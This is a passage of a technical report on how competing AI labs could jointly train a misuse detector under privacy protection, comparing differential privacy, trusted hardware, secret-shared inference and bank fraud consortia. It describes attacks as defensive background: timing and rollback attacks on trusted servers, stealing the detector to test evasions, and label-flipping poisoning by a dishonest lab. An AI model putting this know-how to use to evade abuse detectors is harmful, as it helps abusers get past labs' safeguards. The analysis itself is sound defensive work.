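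Maddock and colleagues had already compared random tests with tests chosen from noisy histograms. Each histogram uses up some of the privacy guarantee. With 100 trees of depth 4 and 50 features, choosing the tests takes 20,000 noisy calculations, whereas random tests need 100, one for the leaves of each tree. The noise needed in each calculation grows with the square root of the number of calculations, so using histograms means adding about 14 times as much noise to each one. The table shows the AUC on four public datasets.

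| Dataset | Histograms, 25 trees | Random tests, 300 trees | Random tests in batches, 200 trees, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.756 | 0.849 | 0.819 |
| Credit 1 | 0.752 | 0.798 | 0.759 |
| Credit 2 | 0.658 | 0.734 | 0.720 |
| Income | 0.801 | 0.872 | 0.860 |

The paper gives ε for the first two columns as 0.5 in one place and 1 in another, but both columns use the same value. In the last column, the participants train 20 trees at a time and update the errors only after each batch, so they need ten rounds of updates instead of 200. Under strict privacy, training in batches was often more accurate than updating after every tree.

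Maddock and colleagues handle features that have a few extreme values by using part of the privacy budget for noisy histograms of H in the first few trees. They merge bins with almost no data and split crowded ones, then draw later thresholds from the new bins. On Credit 1, which has many skewed features, five rounds of this adjustment raised AUC from 0.782 to 0.846 at ε = 1. Taking logarithms instead gave 0.834, but the labs would have to know beforehand which features need it.

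S-BDT improves on this work mainly by using less noise. Each tree trains on a random sample of the records, sometimes as little as 0.5 percent. The privacy guarantee is stronger because nobody knows which records were sampled. S-BDT also puts less of the noise into G and more into H. At ε = 0.02 on the income data, Maddock and colleagues' method reached an AUC of 0.791. Sampling raised it to 0.811, and the better division of noise raised it to 0.825.

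### MammothDP and the machine that trains the model

MammothDP runs S-BDT inside a trusted execution environment instead of using secure aggregation. The same kind of hardware also fixed one of SecureBoost's leaks. Kirschte and colleagues designed MammothDP for studying health records on a server whose operator may be hostile. Nobody has announced a test on labs' account data, but labs would face a similar risk if a cloud company or a rival ran the server.

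The team's timing attack, described in the first section, could detect a single record despite an ε of 0.1. An operator can also interrupt the program after each instruction and follow a record through the tree. Because the tree's tests are public, the path reveals the range in which the record's values lie. Arithmetic can leak information too, because some processors take more than 200 clock cycles to multiply numbers very close to zero but only four to multiply ordinary ones.

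MammothDP removes these differences by doing the same work for every record. It evaluates every test in the tree, including those the record would never reach, and then selects the right leaf with a mask of 0s and 1s. It goes through the whole dataset for every tree, even if the tree uses only a small sample. The team checked the compiled program with 100 random inputs for each component and found no differences in the instructions executed or the memory addresses used.

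The total time still depends on the number of records, so each data owner adds a random number of dummy records, about 10,000 on average, with a typical variation of 5,000. This adds only 0.001 to ε, but it hides only small differences in size. The operator could still tell a lab with one million accounts from one with two million.

An operator can also mount a rollback attack by restoring the environment to an earlier saved state and making it train again. If each run draws fresh noise, the average of 100 runs has a tenth of the noise. An earlier defence, ElephantDP, prevents the operator from collecting the extra results but not from starting the extra runs, so the operator can still collect timing information from each run by shutting it down before it finishes. MammothDP records each new input in protected storage before the calculation starts. After a crash, it can repeat the calculation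 only for the latest input, and it reuses the same random numbers, so averaging the results does not reduce the noise.

Choosing a model's settings can also reveal something about the data. Developers usually train many models with different settings and keep the best, and an unusual record can influence which one they keep. Private tuning methods multiply ε by two or three. Peinemann and colleagues didn't include this increase, so their results at very small ε are somewhat optimistic.

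MammothDP fixes 15 settings in advance and adapts only the number of trees. Training stops when the noisy gradient sums change sign clearly enough that noise alone is unlikely to explain it. This adds no further leakage because the procedure has already released those sums. The reasoning behind the rule applies to predicting numbers, such as insurance costs, where it clearly improved accuracy over a fixed number of trees. For yes-or-no classification, which includes misuse detection, it helped only at small ε. On the three datasets where a comparison was possible, MammothDP was less accurate than S-BDT with settings tuned without regard to privacy.

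With the fixed settings, no early stopping and 6,000 trees, AUC was 0.852 on credit records, 0.900 on the income data and 0.971 on spam. But those scores are for ε = 10, which allows an outcome of training to be up to 22,000 times as likely with a given record as without it. With 600 trees, AUC was 0.844, 0.884 and 0.952. Fewer trees worked better at small ε, because the noise in each tree grows with the number of trees.

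The uniform calculations make S-BDT between 1.6 and 69.4 times slower. Rollback protection adds about five seconds to each training call, and the trusted environment adds up to another five. Training a tree on a million records takes about eight seconds, so 100 trees would take about 13 minutes and 6,000 would take about 13 hours. Squirrel would take an estimated five to six hours to train 100 trees. It provides no differential privacy, but it doesn't require the labs to trust a chip manufacturer.

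Each retraining can add to the privacy loss. If the labs trained a new model every week at ε = 0.1, the total for an account that stayed in the data all year could reach 5.2. S-BDT reduces the problem by tracking how much each record has contributed. Records that have used little of their privacy budget can help train later trees without weakening the guarantee, which would be useful when a new kind of abuse appears.

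### What a guarantee for one account leaves open

The guarantee weakens as the group it covers grows, because ε increases in proportion to the number of accounts, and δ increases too. If ε is 0.1 for one account, it is 1 for ten accounts, 10 for a hundred, and 2,400 for the 24,000 accounts in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed. The factor e^2400 has more than a thousand digits, so there is effectively no guarantee for a group of that size.

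This multiplication gives only an upper limit on the leakage. But if all 24,000 accounts land in the same leaf of the first tree, they contribute −12,000 to G, while the noise at ε = 0.1 is about 324. Anyone who sees the noisy sum can tell that something large is there. A group of 100 similar accounts contributes −50, which is too small to distinguish from the noise in any single tree.

Differential privacy can hide whether one customer was in the data because a good classifier doesn't depend on any one customer. But the classifier does have to learn what a large campaign looks like. If the noise hid everything about that campaign, the classifier couldn't use it to detect the next one, however well the noise was designed.

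The same applies to a lab's overall abuse rate. In the example with a million accounts, the noise at ε = 1 shifts the estimated number of fast accounts by about 72 out of 100,000, so Lab A could subtract its own accounts and know its rivals' combined total almost exactly. Preen and Smith raise the related problem of a result showing that every member of a group has the same label. They consider differential privacy a poor protection against this, partly because the group's size may not be known in advance. If a leaf shows that practically every customer of a certain reseller is abusive, the labs learn something about all of those customers, including any who were not in the training data.

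A business customer may have hundreds of accounts, so the labs could count them all as a single record and cap their combined influence on the model. The promised ε would then apply to the whole company, but the model would learn less from large customers. Resellers would escape the cap by registering under many names, which is useful here because the classifier should learn from them.

The labs could in principle apply differential privacy to a whole lab. Training would then have to be almost equally likely to produce a given model whether or not lab B took part, whatever its data contained. Suppose each lab summarises its evidence about a leaf as a number between −1 and 1. With three labs, the sum can't exceed 3. For 100 sums and a total ε of 1, the noise added to each would be about 51, which would hide the evidence. With 3,000 participants, the sum could reach 3,000, and the same noise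 would have little effect. Three labs could reduce the noise to 1, but ε would then exceed 100.

Hiding only the most sensitive totals would be less demanding. If every lab contributed the same number of accounts, with the same share of abusive ones, the joint sums would no longer reveal how large each lab is or how much abuse it has. The labs would have to correct the model's scores afterwards, because the training data wouldn't reflect the real abuse rate. The largest lab would also leave most of its accounts unused, and the model could still reveal what kinds of abuse the labs had seen.

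### Three ways to hold the model

The simplest arrangement gives every lab a copy of the finished model. Each lab can score accounts on its own machines with negligible computation, and nobody else learns which accounts it checks. Every lab can also read all the thresholds and leaf values and run unlimited experiments on the model. Differential privacy makes copies safer for the individual customers whose data trained the model, but it doesn't hide the thresholds from abusers, who want to know how the detector works.

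The labs could instead let one organisation host the model and return only scores. Each query would take one round trip over the internet, and the host could limit the number of queries or look for suspicious series of nearly identical accounts. The labs would no longer see the model file, but the host would see the file and every account it scores, and would learn how many accounts each lab checks. A trusted execution environment could hide the accounts and the model from the host.

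Encryption could hide the accounts too. *SilentWood* (2024) presents a protocol for private queries to boosted trees. Every hidden account has to pass through all the trees, as in secure training. The host could also return only whether an account is above or below the threshold. Each answer would then reveal less, but some membership attacks need only such yes-or-no answers.

In the third arrangement, the model stays in secret shares, and the servers that hold them calculate each score together. No single server can read the model or the account. The main difficulty is delay, because earlier two-server protocols require the servers to exchange messages repeatedly during each query. In one of these protocols, a tree of depth 4 needs seven rounds, which take 0.28 seconds if each round takes 40 milliseconds.

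*Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026) eliminates these exchanges. The lab first downloads an encrypted list of which feature each test uses. For 1,500 tests and 50 features, the list has 75,000 entries, but the lab downloads it only once. To score an account, the lab uses the list to prepare encrypted inputs for both servers, which then calculate separately. The system sends a twentieth as much data as the best earlier protocol and computes 2.7 times as fast. It also works with boosted trees.

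The protocol can also detect a cheating server. The lab chooses a secret number, say 7, encrypts it, and sends it to the servers. They must return both the result and the result multiplied by 7. If the result is 3, the second number must be 21. A server that changes the 3 to a 4 would also have to change the 21 to 28, which it can't do reliably without knowing the secret number.

Two conditions might be hard for the labs to meet. The protocol assumes that the model's supplier knows the model and can encrypt it, but if the labs trained the model in secret shares, nobody would have seen it. The protocol also assumes that the two servers don't collude. Li and Zhang suggest using Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, but neither company is neutral among AI labs.

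*Enhanced Outsourced and Secure Inference for Tall Sparse Decision Trees* (Quijano, Halkidis and colleagues, 2025) places each level of a tree at a separate host. An account passes from one host to the next until it reaches a leaf, and each host takes less than a second. Many accounts reach a leaf early. In one medical dataset, the average was at level 2.8 and the deepest at level 9. Stopping early saves time, but users can infer the leaf's depth from the delay. Random waits of 0.5 to 1 second would hide the difference between neighbouring levels. Quijano and colleagues acknowledge that users can also estimate the tree's thresholds through repeated queries, and recommend slowing those queries down.

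At a second per level, scoring a million accounts one at a time on a single four-level tree would take 46 days, so the design suits occasional checks on suspicious accounts. Scoring in large batches is far more efficient. At the speed Lu and colleagues measured for secret comparisons on a local network, running 1,500 tests on a million accounts would take about 55 minutes, plus the time to select the right features in secret.

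| | A copy for each lab | A hosted service | A secret-shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the model | Every lab | The host | Nobody, unless servers collude |
| Who sees the accounts being scored | Only the lab that asks | The host, unless hardware or encryption hides them | Only the lab that asks |
| What others learn about a lab's queries | Nothing | Their number and timing | Their number and timing |
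| Cost of a query | Negligible | One exchange over the internet | Up to several rounds, or roughly an hour per million accounts |
| What one break-in exposes | The whole model | The whole model at the host, only scores at a lab | Only scores at a lab, nothing readable at a server |

Each additional copy gives abusers another place to steal the model from or another employee to bribe. With a stolen copy, they could test millions of imaginary accounts without the labs knowing and register only those that pass. If the model stays with a host or split into shares, abusers have to either break into a lab's query system, where unusual activity is easier to notice, or experiment with real accounts, which cost money and may get banned.

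Using the same detector everywhere creates a problem that hiding the model doesn't solve. Today, a distiller that learns how to avoid detection at lab A has to repeat the work at labs B and C. With a joint model, an evasion that works at one lab will probably work at all of them, and the distiller can experiment wherever accounts are cheapest. The labs could make this harder by combining the joint score with their own detectors and choosing different cut-offs. They could also wait a random number of days before closing an account, so that its owner can't tell which behaviour led to the closure, but the owner could continue the abuse in the meantime.

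## Banks that train fraud detectors together

Banks are the closest precedent for a joint misuse classifier. They compete with one another, hold confidential records and face criminals who spread their activity over several institutions. Some of their experiments also measured how much more a joint model detects than one institution's own model, a question the protocol papers leave open. Nearly all of these experiments used artificial transactions, and none of the privately trained models described below had reached live use when its developers reported on it.

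Banks share fraud records openly. *Starlit* (Abadi, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) states that members of Cifas, a British non-profit that runs a fraud database, reported more than 350,000 cases in 2019. In 2004, the British company Jaywing set up a syndicate in which major banks pooled data on fraudulent applications, which Jaywing used to develop detection models. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025), which makes the company's case for newer methods, adds that when one bank tightens its checks, criminals move to smaller banks and payment firms with weaker checks.

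### Swift and other trials run by banks

Swift is a cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes Swift's plan for a joint detector. Swift sends a copy of its anomaly detection model to each bank. Each bank trains its copy further on its own records and returns only the changes to the model. A server combines the changes inside a trusted execution environment, using secure aggregation to hide which bank contributed what, and every bank receives the improved model.

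In September 2025, Swift (2025) announced that in a trial with 13 banks and ten million artificial transactions, a joint model was "twice as effective" at identifying known fraud as a model trained on one institution's data. The announcement doesn't give the detection rates or name the baseline institution. The rate could have risen from 10 to 20 percent or from 45 to 90, and a small bank with few fraud cases of its own would be an easy baseline to beat. In a separate test, banks checked with one another in real time whether an account was already under suspicion. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

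Swift also has a fraud detector in live use, but banks don't train it together. In 2025, after announcing tests on customers' live traffic, Swift added AI to its Payment Controls service, which flags suspicious payments for small and medium-sized banks. Swift already handles payment messages as the network's operator, so it can train a detector without asking rival banks to cooperate on a protocol.

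J.P. Morgan reports a similar trial with the banks BNY and RBC that used NVIDIA's NVFlare software and differential privacy. The joint model outperformed models trained at a single bank and performed nearly as well as one trained on pooled data. The improvement was clearest for types of fraud that were rare at any one bank, such as some location-based fraud. Lab C benefited in the same way in the earlier example. J.P. Morgan doesn't give the size of the improvement in its summary.

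A Japanese trial came closer to real conditions. In 2020, the government research institute NICT and five banks, including MUFG, began testing DeepProtect, which combines federated learning with homomorphic encryption. The trial appears to have used the banks' own transactions.

### The prize challenge of 2022 and 2023

The British and American governments ran a competition for privacy-preserving fraud detection that produced more detailed results. Swift supplied artificial payment records, and a second artificial dataset imitated banks' information about the account holders. Innovate UK's *PETs Prize Challenges Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief 1* (2022) puts the total size at about four million rows and explains that artificial data reduced the security burden on the teams.

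The competition also tested the teams' privacy claims. According to Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge*, seven American teams completed a system for financial crime, and four went on to a final round in which independent researchers received the code and had two and a half weeks to attack it. The judges considered the results. All the top teams used differential privacy, and the first- and third-place teams used XGBoost.

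Starlit, which shared first prize in the British competition, uses SecureBoost. Swift holds the labels, so its role resembles lab A's in the earlier example. Training takes four steps.

1. Swift gives each payment a random number and sends that number, with the customer's account number, to the banks at both ends.
2. Swift and each bank use private set intersection to check whether their records of the customer's name and address agree.
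3. The bank looks up whether it has flagged the customer as suspicious. It randomly changes some of these flags, for differential privacy, and sends them to a separate collector under the payment's random number.
4. Swift and the collector train boosted trees with SecureBoost.

The collector sees flags without knowing whose they are, but it can count the payments between every pair of banks. Swift learns how many customers each bank has, and SecureBoost's own leaks remain. Abadi and colleagues disclose all of these leaks. Rival labs would probably object to revealing their customer counts.

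Training ten small trees took 1.1 hours, but the random changes to the flags were a bigger problem than the speed. Most accounts have no flag, so even a slightly higher chance of adding a false one noticeably reduced accuracy.

Abadi and colleagues and the third-placed American team each compared their system with a model trained on all the data in one place. This comparison measures how much performance is lost to privacy protection, but not how much is gained by cooperating. *A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection* (Zhang, Drew and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which each bank runs a small neural network that converts an account's status into a few numbers. Swift adds these numbers to its own payment data and trains XGBoost on the combined data.

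Both teams measured quality by AUPRC, which averages precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) over all levels of recall (the share of fraud found). A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.001 if one payment in 900 is fraudulent. Zhang and colleagues' model scored 0.70 with pooled data and 0.68 in the private version with noise. XGBoost did much better than an ordinary neural network, which scored 0.56 on the pooled data.

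Splitting the account data among up to ten banks made no difference in this test, but with 50 or more, AUPRC fell to 0.53. The banks had combined their neural networks only once, at the end of training. When 100 banks combined them at least every five passes through the data, AUPRC returned to 0.70. A consortium of a few labs would be unlikely to have this problem.

*HybridFL* (Khan, ten Thij and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of cooperation using about 810,000 of Swift's artificial payments and ten banks. A model trained only on the payment network's data found 19 percent of the fraud. Joint training with the banks raised this to 75 percent, and pooling all the data raised it to 82 percent. In a batch with 1,000 fraudulent payments, the joint model would catch 750 and raise about 65 false alarms.

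The improvement from 19 to 75 percent overstates the benefit, because Khan and colleagues flagged only payments that scored above 0.5. The network's own model ranked many other fraudulent payments fairly high, and a lower cut-off would have caught some of them. AUPRC, which covers all cut-offs, rose from 0.65 to 0.78. HybridFL also doesn't protect the numbers that banks send to the network, so these results don't yet show the benefit of a private system.

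Much of the gain may come from one column in the artificial data, the banks' flag on each account. A team from the payment company Visa noticed that this flag was the only information the banks added, and simplified it to "normal" or "abnormal". Its system calculated each update to the model twice, once for each possible flag, and used secure computation to select the correct one without revealing the flag. A payment network that could ask banks about flags might therefore get much of the benefit without joint training. For labs, the equivalent would be the secret column, described earlier, on other labs' bans.

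### How much cooperation added for banks

In the prize data, the payment network started with only part of the information. A bank, like a lab, knows much more about its customers, so it is a more demanding baseline. The BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England used this baseline in *Project Hertha*. BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks.

Hertha's artificial data covers 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions. About 1 percent of the accounts belong to money laundering schemes. Each bank trains XGBoost on all the data it has about its own customers. The payment network trains another model on all the banks' payments, using only the time, amount, purpose and coded identifiers. The network then sends each bank risk scores for its accounts, which the bank adds to its own table as one more feature.

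Every model had to flag 1 percent of accounts, which makes the results easy to compare. In a typical group of 10,000 accounts, 100 of them illicit, the banks' own models would flag 44 illicit accounts and 56 innocent ones. With the network's score, they would flag 49 illicit and 51 innocent. The BIS Innovation Hub calls this a "material, but small improvement".

The network's score helped most with schemes that passed money through many accounts at several banks. It helped little with schemes that involved few accounts or mixed cash with other kinds of payment, and for a few patterns the banks did slightly better without it. Relying on the network's score alone was worse than using only the banks' models. Banks did best when they used past investigations to learn where the score was useful.

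Phase 1 of Project Aurora, an earlier project that BIS (2023) concluded in May 2023, reported a larger gain. It also used artificial data and tested what banks could detect alone, within one country and across borders. Its best-known result is that cooperation with privacy protection could find up to three times as many money launderers. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora*, the full report, shows that this result compares machine learning on shared data with fixed rules at separate banks. The rules found at most 25 percent of the launderers, and machine learning without cooperation found more than twice as many. Sharing encrypted and noisy data across borders raised the share found to about 75 percent, so cooperation itself improved detection by a factor of no more than about 1.5.

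| Test | Baseline | Baseline found | Joint system found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift and 13 banks | One institution's model | No rate announced | Twice as much fraud |
| Khan and colleagues | The payment network's model | 19% of fraud | 75% |
| Hertha, known patterns | Banks' own models | 52% of illicit accounts | 57% |
| Hertha, new patterns | Banks' own models | 33% of illicit accounts | 41% |
| Aurora, data shared across borders | Banks' fixed rules | Up to 25% of launderers | About 75% |
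| Aurora, data shared across borders | Banks' own machine learning | About 50% or more | About 75% |

Aurora also tested federated learning, which is closer to what labs would do with horizontal data, but the results were weaker. Federated learning produced 40 percent fewer false alarms than the rules, about the same reduction as machine learning at separate banks. Sharing the data across borders produced 80 percent fewer. The report gives inconsistent detection rates for federated learning. In the detailed results, it found slightly under 70 percent of launderers. According to the summary, it found twice as many as the rules did, which would be about 50 percent and hardly better than no cooperation.

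The results were weaker because federated learning teaches each bank what suspicious accounts look like, but not how accounts at different banks are connected. The reseller who spread payment cards over three labs would benefit from the same gap. Encrypting all the transactions and analysing them in one place might have solved this, but the encrypted data was too large to process, even with 70 gigabytes of memory.

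All the rates in the table come from artificial data, so they are limited evidence about real crime. Hertha's designers built the money laundering schemes from published reports and expert advice. If they had spread each scheme over more banks, cooperation would probably have looked more useful. A lab's gain would probably be closer to Hertha's than Swift's, because a lab already has detailed records of its own accounts. A small lab with few confirmed cases might gain more. These are guesses, since nobody has published such a comparison for labs.

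### What banks have that labs lack

Banks had official support for these projects. Governments organised the prize challenge, and NIST notes that teams could consult Britain's data protection and financial regulators or FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency. Regulators also already expect banks to monitor their customers for financial crime, and a better detector helps them do that. The law is less clear on whether AI labs may run such projects, and no regulator plays a comparable role for them.

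Despite official support, the banks' joint models haven't come into use. The projects avoided many legal questions by using artificial data, and Hertha left those questions out of its scope. In July 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub described a second phase of Aurora that would seek trials in real conditions. The first phase had identified legal, regulatory, data protection and technical obstacles to such trials.

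Banks also have the advantage of common records. A payment has an amount, a currency, a time, a sender and a receiver, whichever bank handles it. The BIS Innovation Hub hopes ISO 20022, an international standard for payment messages, will supply more fields that mean the same everywhere. Labs have no such standard for their logs. Hertha suggests a short standard could be enough to start with, because the network found 39 percent of illicit accounts using only a few fields, close to the banks' 44 percent. Labs might begin with the time and size of each request and a coded payment identifier.

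Labels matter more than the number of fields. When Hertha's payment network searched for unusual accounts without any confirmed cases to learn from, it found 6 percent of the illicit accounts instead of 39 percent. Banks get confirmed cases from their investigations, and victims often report fraud. Distillation campaigns have no such victims to report them, so labs have to find most cases themselves. The BIS Innovation Hub recommends that banks report the outcome of each investigation to the network so that it can retrain its model. Labs would need a similar arrangement, and they would have to agree on what counts as abuse.

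Labs also have fewer potential partners than banks do. Swift's trial had 13 banks, while the Frontier Model Forum has six members. A small group may reach agreement faster, but secure aggregation hides each member's contribution less well.

Hertha shows how much detection can suffer when criminals change their methods. Banks' own models found 52 percent of accounts in familiar schemes but only 33 percent in schemes left out of training. The network's score helped more with the unfamiliar schemes, raising detection to 41 percent. With that score included, a newer neural network outperformed XGBoost on these schemes, with an average precision (a measure similar to AUPRC) of 0.24 compared with 0.15. The two models were almost equal on familiar schemes. Distillers also adapt quickly, so labs might want a neural network alongside the trees, even though it would be harder to train securely.

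The biggest difference between banks and AI labs is that a payment network connects the banks. Every payment from one bank to another appears in both banks' records and passes through an operator that can see where the money goes next. Accounts at two labs have no such connection. The nearest equivalents are the aggregators that resell several labs' models and the payment processors that see the same card at several labs. Either could copy Hertha's design by scoring customers on their behaviour across labs and sending each lab the scores for its own accounts. The labs wouldn't have to train anything together, but the aggregator or processor would have to agree to report on its own customers.

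## False data, differing labels and the incentive to cheat

Rival labs would have to rely on data they can't inspect, whichever protocol they chose. Cryptography can show that a lab performed the agreed calculation, but not that its logs and labels are accurate. Labs may define abuse differently. A lab may also cheat because a better joint detector helps its competitors too, and careless reviewers or intruders may corrupt a lab's records without its knowledge. Researchers have studied these problems with other data and participants, so their results apply to AI labs only by inference.

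### When labs define abuse differently

Suppose 30 of lab B's 36 abusive fast accounts belong to security researchers who scan company networks for weaknesses. Labs A and C forbid this, but lab B decides to permit it and relabels the 30 accounts as innocent. Now only 50 of the 100 fast accounts count as abusive, so their G changes from −30 to 0. The gain of the split on speed falls from 107.7 to

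gain = ½ [ 430²/226 + 0²/26 − 430²/251 ] ≈ 40.7

The leaf number is 0, so fast accounts score 50 percent, just as they did before training. That is too low for lab A, where 84 percent of fast accounts are abusive, and too high for lab B, where the share is now 13 percent.

Lab B changed only 3 percent of all labels, and random mistakes at that rate would do much less harm. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2016) proves that if every label has the same probability η of being wrong, and each node has enough records, the noise multiplies a common measure of a split's gain by (1 − 2η)². This factor is the same for every split, so the best split stays the best. It also applies to XGBoost's first tree in the example, because a wrong label reverses the sign of a gradient of size 0.5 and leaves H unchanged. With η = 0.03, the gain would fall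 only to about 95. A policy difference does more harm because it changes the labels of exactly the accounts that a useful split isolates.

The labs could train only on conduct that all of them forbid. If they left out the 30 researchers, the gain would be 61.5 and fast accounts would score 69 percent. Labs A and C would also have to leave out any researchers they had banned for scanning. A very narrow definition, such as distillation through fraudulent accounts, would produce more consistent labels but fewer examples.

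Alternatively, each lab could finish the joint model with a few trees trained on its own labels. Lab A's first tree would raise the score for its fast accounts from an uninformative 50 percent to 78 percent, and lab B's would lower the score for its fast accounts from 50 to 20 percent. Lab C's score would stay at 50 percent because two of its fast accounts are abusive and two are innocent. Adding separate trees works for labs with plenty of data, while a small lab gains more from a common definition of abuse.

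### Why a lab might cheat

Suppose the labels are the original ones, except that lab A marks its 42 abusive fast accounts as innocent. Each false label adds 1 to G, so the joint G for fast accounts is 12 instead of −30, and they score 39 percent instead of 76. If lab A can see or infer G, it can subtract 42 and calculate the correct leaf number for its own use. Its rivals can't make this correction because they don't know how many labels are false.

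Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, analyse this temptation with game theory. In their basic model, several competitors want to estimate the same average. Each has the same number of records and is supposed to send a server the average of its own data, but it may add random noise or a shift. The server returns the mean of all the messages. Each competitor then corrects for its own distortion and decides how much weight to give the result and how much to give its own data. Its reward is

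reward = rivals' average squared error − λ × own squared error

The number λ expresses how much a competitor cares about its own accuracy compared with harming its rivals.

If one of three labs adds noise with variance α², the server's mean contains a third of that noise, and each rival's squared error rises by α²/9 if it fully trusts the result. The lab's own error doesn't change, so it always gains by adding more noise. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no Nash equilibrium in which every player's distortion is limited. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The model also covers withholding data, because hiding a random part of one's records has the same effect as adding moderate noise.

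Under their first remedy, each participant pays a constant C times the squared distance between its message and the mean, and the others split the money equally. With three labs, lab A's noise shifts the difference between its own message and the mean by two-thirds of the noise's size, and the difference for each rival by one-third. On average, lab A pays an extra 4Cα²/9 and gets back Cα²/9, a net cost of Cα²/3. This exceeds the benefit of α²/9 when C is greater than 1/3. With only two labs, both messages are always equally far from the mean, so the payments cancel and no value of C deters cheating.

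If everyone is honest, the expected net payment is zero. With three labs, the proof guarantees that each is better off taking part if the other two are honest and λ is above 3/4.

The second remedy involves no money; instead, the server returns a noisier result to any participant whose message is far from the mean. Dorner and colleagues later corrected their proof for this rule after an attempt to check it with a language model and the proof checker Lean. The rule deters only participants who intend to use the joint result, so a lab that already has a good detector might join just to make its rivals' detectors worse. Punishing a lab this way would also leave it with a worse misuse detector, which would harm the victims of the abuse it misses.

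### Whether the model fits AI labs

The payments are designed for participants whose data differs only by chance, but labs have different customers and see different abuse. If labs A, B and C honestly reported that 84, 78 and 50 percent of their fast accounts are abusive, lab C would be furthest from the mean and would pay both of the others. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that honest participants with unusual data may face large payments or stay away. This is a serious flaw for a misuse classifier, because a lab that has seen a new kind of abuse has the most to teach the others and would pay for reporting it. The proofs also don't cover groups of participants who cheat together.

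There is encouraging evidence that the payments work for more than simple averages, but none of it involves trees. Dorner and colleagues extended the payments to models trained over many rounds, but assumed that cheaters could only add random noise. They trained neural networks to recognise handwriting and to classify tweets, with three participants contributing to each step. When the payments were large enough, participants did best by adding almost no noise. Replacing the mean with the median did not remove the need for payments, because participants could do as much damage by adding more noise.

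It is also unclear how much a lab gains when its rivals' detectors fail. If spammers move from lab A to lab B, lab A benefits. But a company that distils lab B's model may later compete with lab A, so lab A has a reason to want lab B's detector to work. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, modelled firms that use shared data to cut their costs, and found that sharing becomes more attractive when the firms' products are less similar and when the learning task is harder. Labs sell similar chatbots, which counts against sharing, but rare and changing abuse is hard to learn from one lab's data, which favours it.

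Labs could have reasons to cheat even if they weren't rivals. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) shows that participants who care only about their own accuracy may still manipulate their updates if their data differs. Lab C, for instance, could exaggerate a kind of abuse common on its service so that the joint model gives it more weight.

### How much harm false data does

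The experiment closest to the three-lab example is in *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026). Three simulated participants each trained 100 trees to recognise network attacks, and all 300 trees voted on each case. One participant reversed some of its labels. The table shows accuracy on a shared test set.

| Labels reversed by one participant | Joint model | That participant's own trees |
|---|---|---|
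| None | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The joint model hardly got worse because 200 honest trees outvoted the other 100. This result comes from a single simulation on data that is easy to classify. It is also weak evidence about boosted trees trained on joint histograms, where the labs' contributions are summed and there is no vote. A lab's influence on a sum depends on how much data it contributes, and in the example lab A alone lowered the score of fast accounts from 76 to 39 percent.

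Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack*, tested boosted trees with Flower's bagging on images of handwritten digits. They varied the share of dishonest participants and the share of labels each one flipped. The attack affected XGBoost and random forests similarly. Both were less accurate with 100 participants than with 10, even when everyone was honest.

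Large groups can tolerate a few bad participants. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024), accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percent when under 5 percent of participants had reversed all their labels. In a group of three labs, one dishonest member is 33 percent of the participants.

Studies of trees trained in one place suggest that corruption does more harm when it is deliberately chosen. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found that a random forest lost accuracy almost in proportion to the share of reversed labels, up to about 60 percent, while gradient boosting held up better. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024), which is unrelated to TimberStrike, tested deliberately chosen changes against two defences. Even with a defence in place, the attack lowered F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision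 and recall, by 0.16 to 0.17 on average.

### Checking data that nobody may see

If a server could read each lab's histogram, its operator could ask lab A why it reported no abuse among its 50 fast accounts. Secure aggregation and MPC hide the histogram, so nobody would notice a false report. *SABLE* (2023) reduces this conflict between privacy and checking by leaving out extreme contributions while they are still encrypted. It worked well in tests with neural networks and images, but three labs are too few for this approach. Dropping the highest and lowest of 84, 78 and 50 percent leaves 78. If lab A falsely reports 0, the same rule leaves 50, so the lie still distorts the result. The rule would also discard honest reports of abuse that only one lab has seen.

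Some MPC protocols protect against malicious parties by attaching secret check values to the shares, so a party can't alter a calculation unnoticed. This would stop a lab from changing the sums halfway through training. It wouldn't stop lab A from entering 42 false labels at the start, because the protocol would process them correctly.

Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) uses one to show that an XGBoost model was trained on a particular hidden dataset. The data's owner first publishes a commitment, which fixes the data without revealing it. The proof then follows every record through the finished trees, rebuilds the histograms from the leaves upward, and checks that each split had the highest gain and each leaf has the correct value.

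For 100 trees trained on about 30,000 credit records, the proof took 22 minutes on a local network and 38 minutes on a wide-area one, and used 61 gigabytes of traffic. The time depended little on the number of records. Under bagging, lab B could use this kind of proof to show that it had trained its trees properly. But Melissaris and colleagues designed the protocol for one data owner and one verifier, so lab B would have to repeat the proof for each rival. The protocol would also need changes to account for the other labs' trees.

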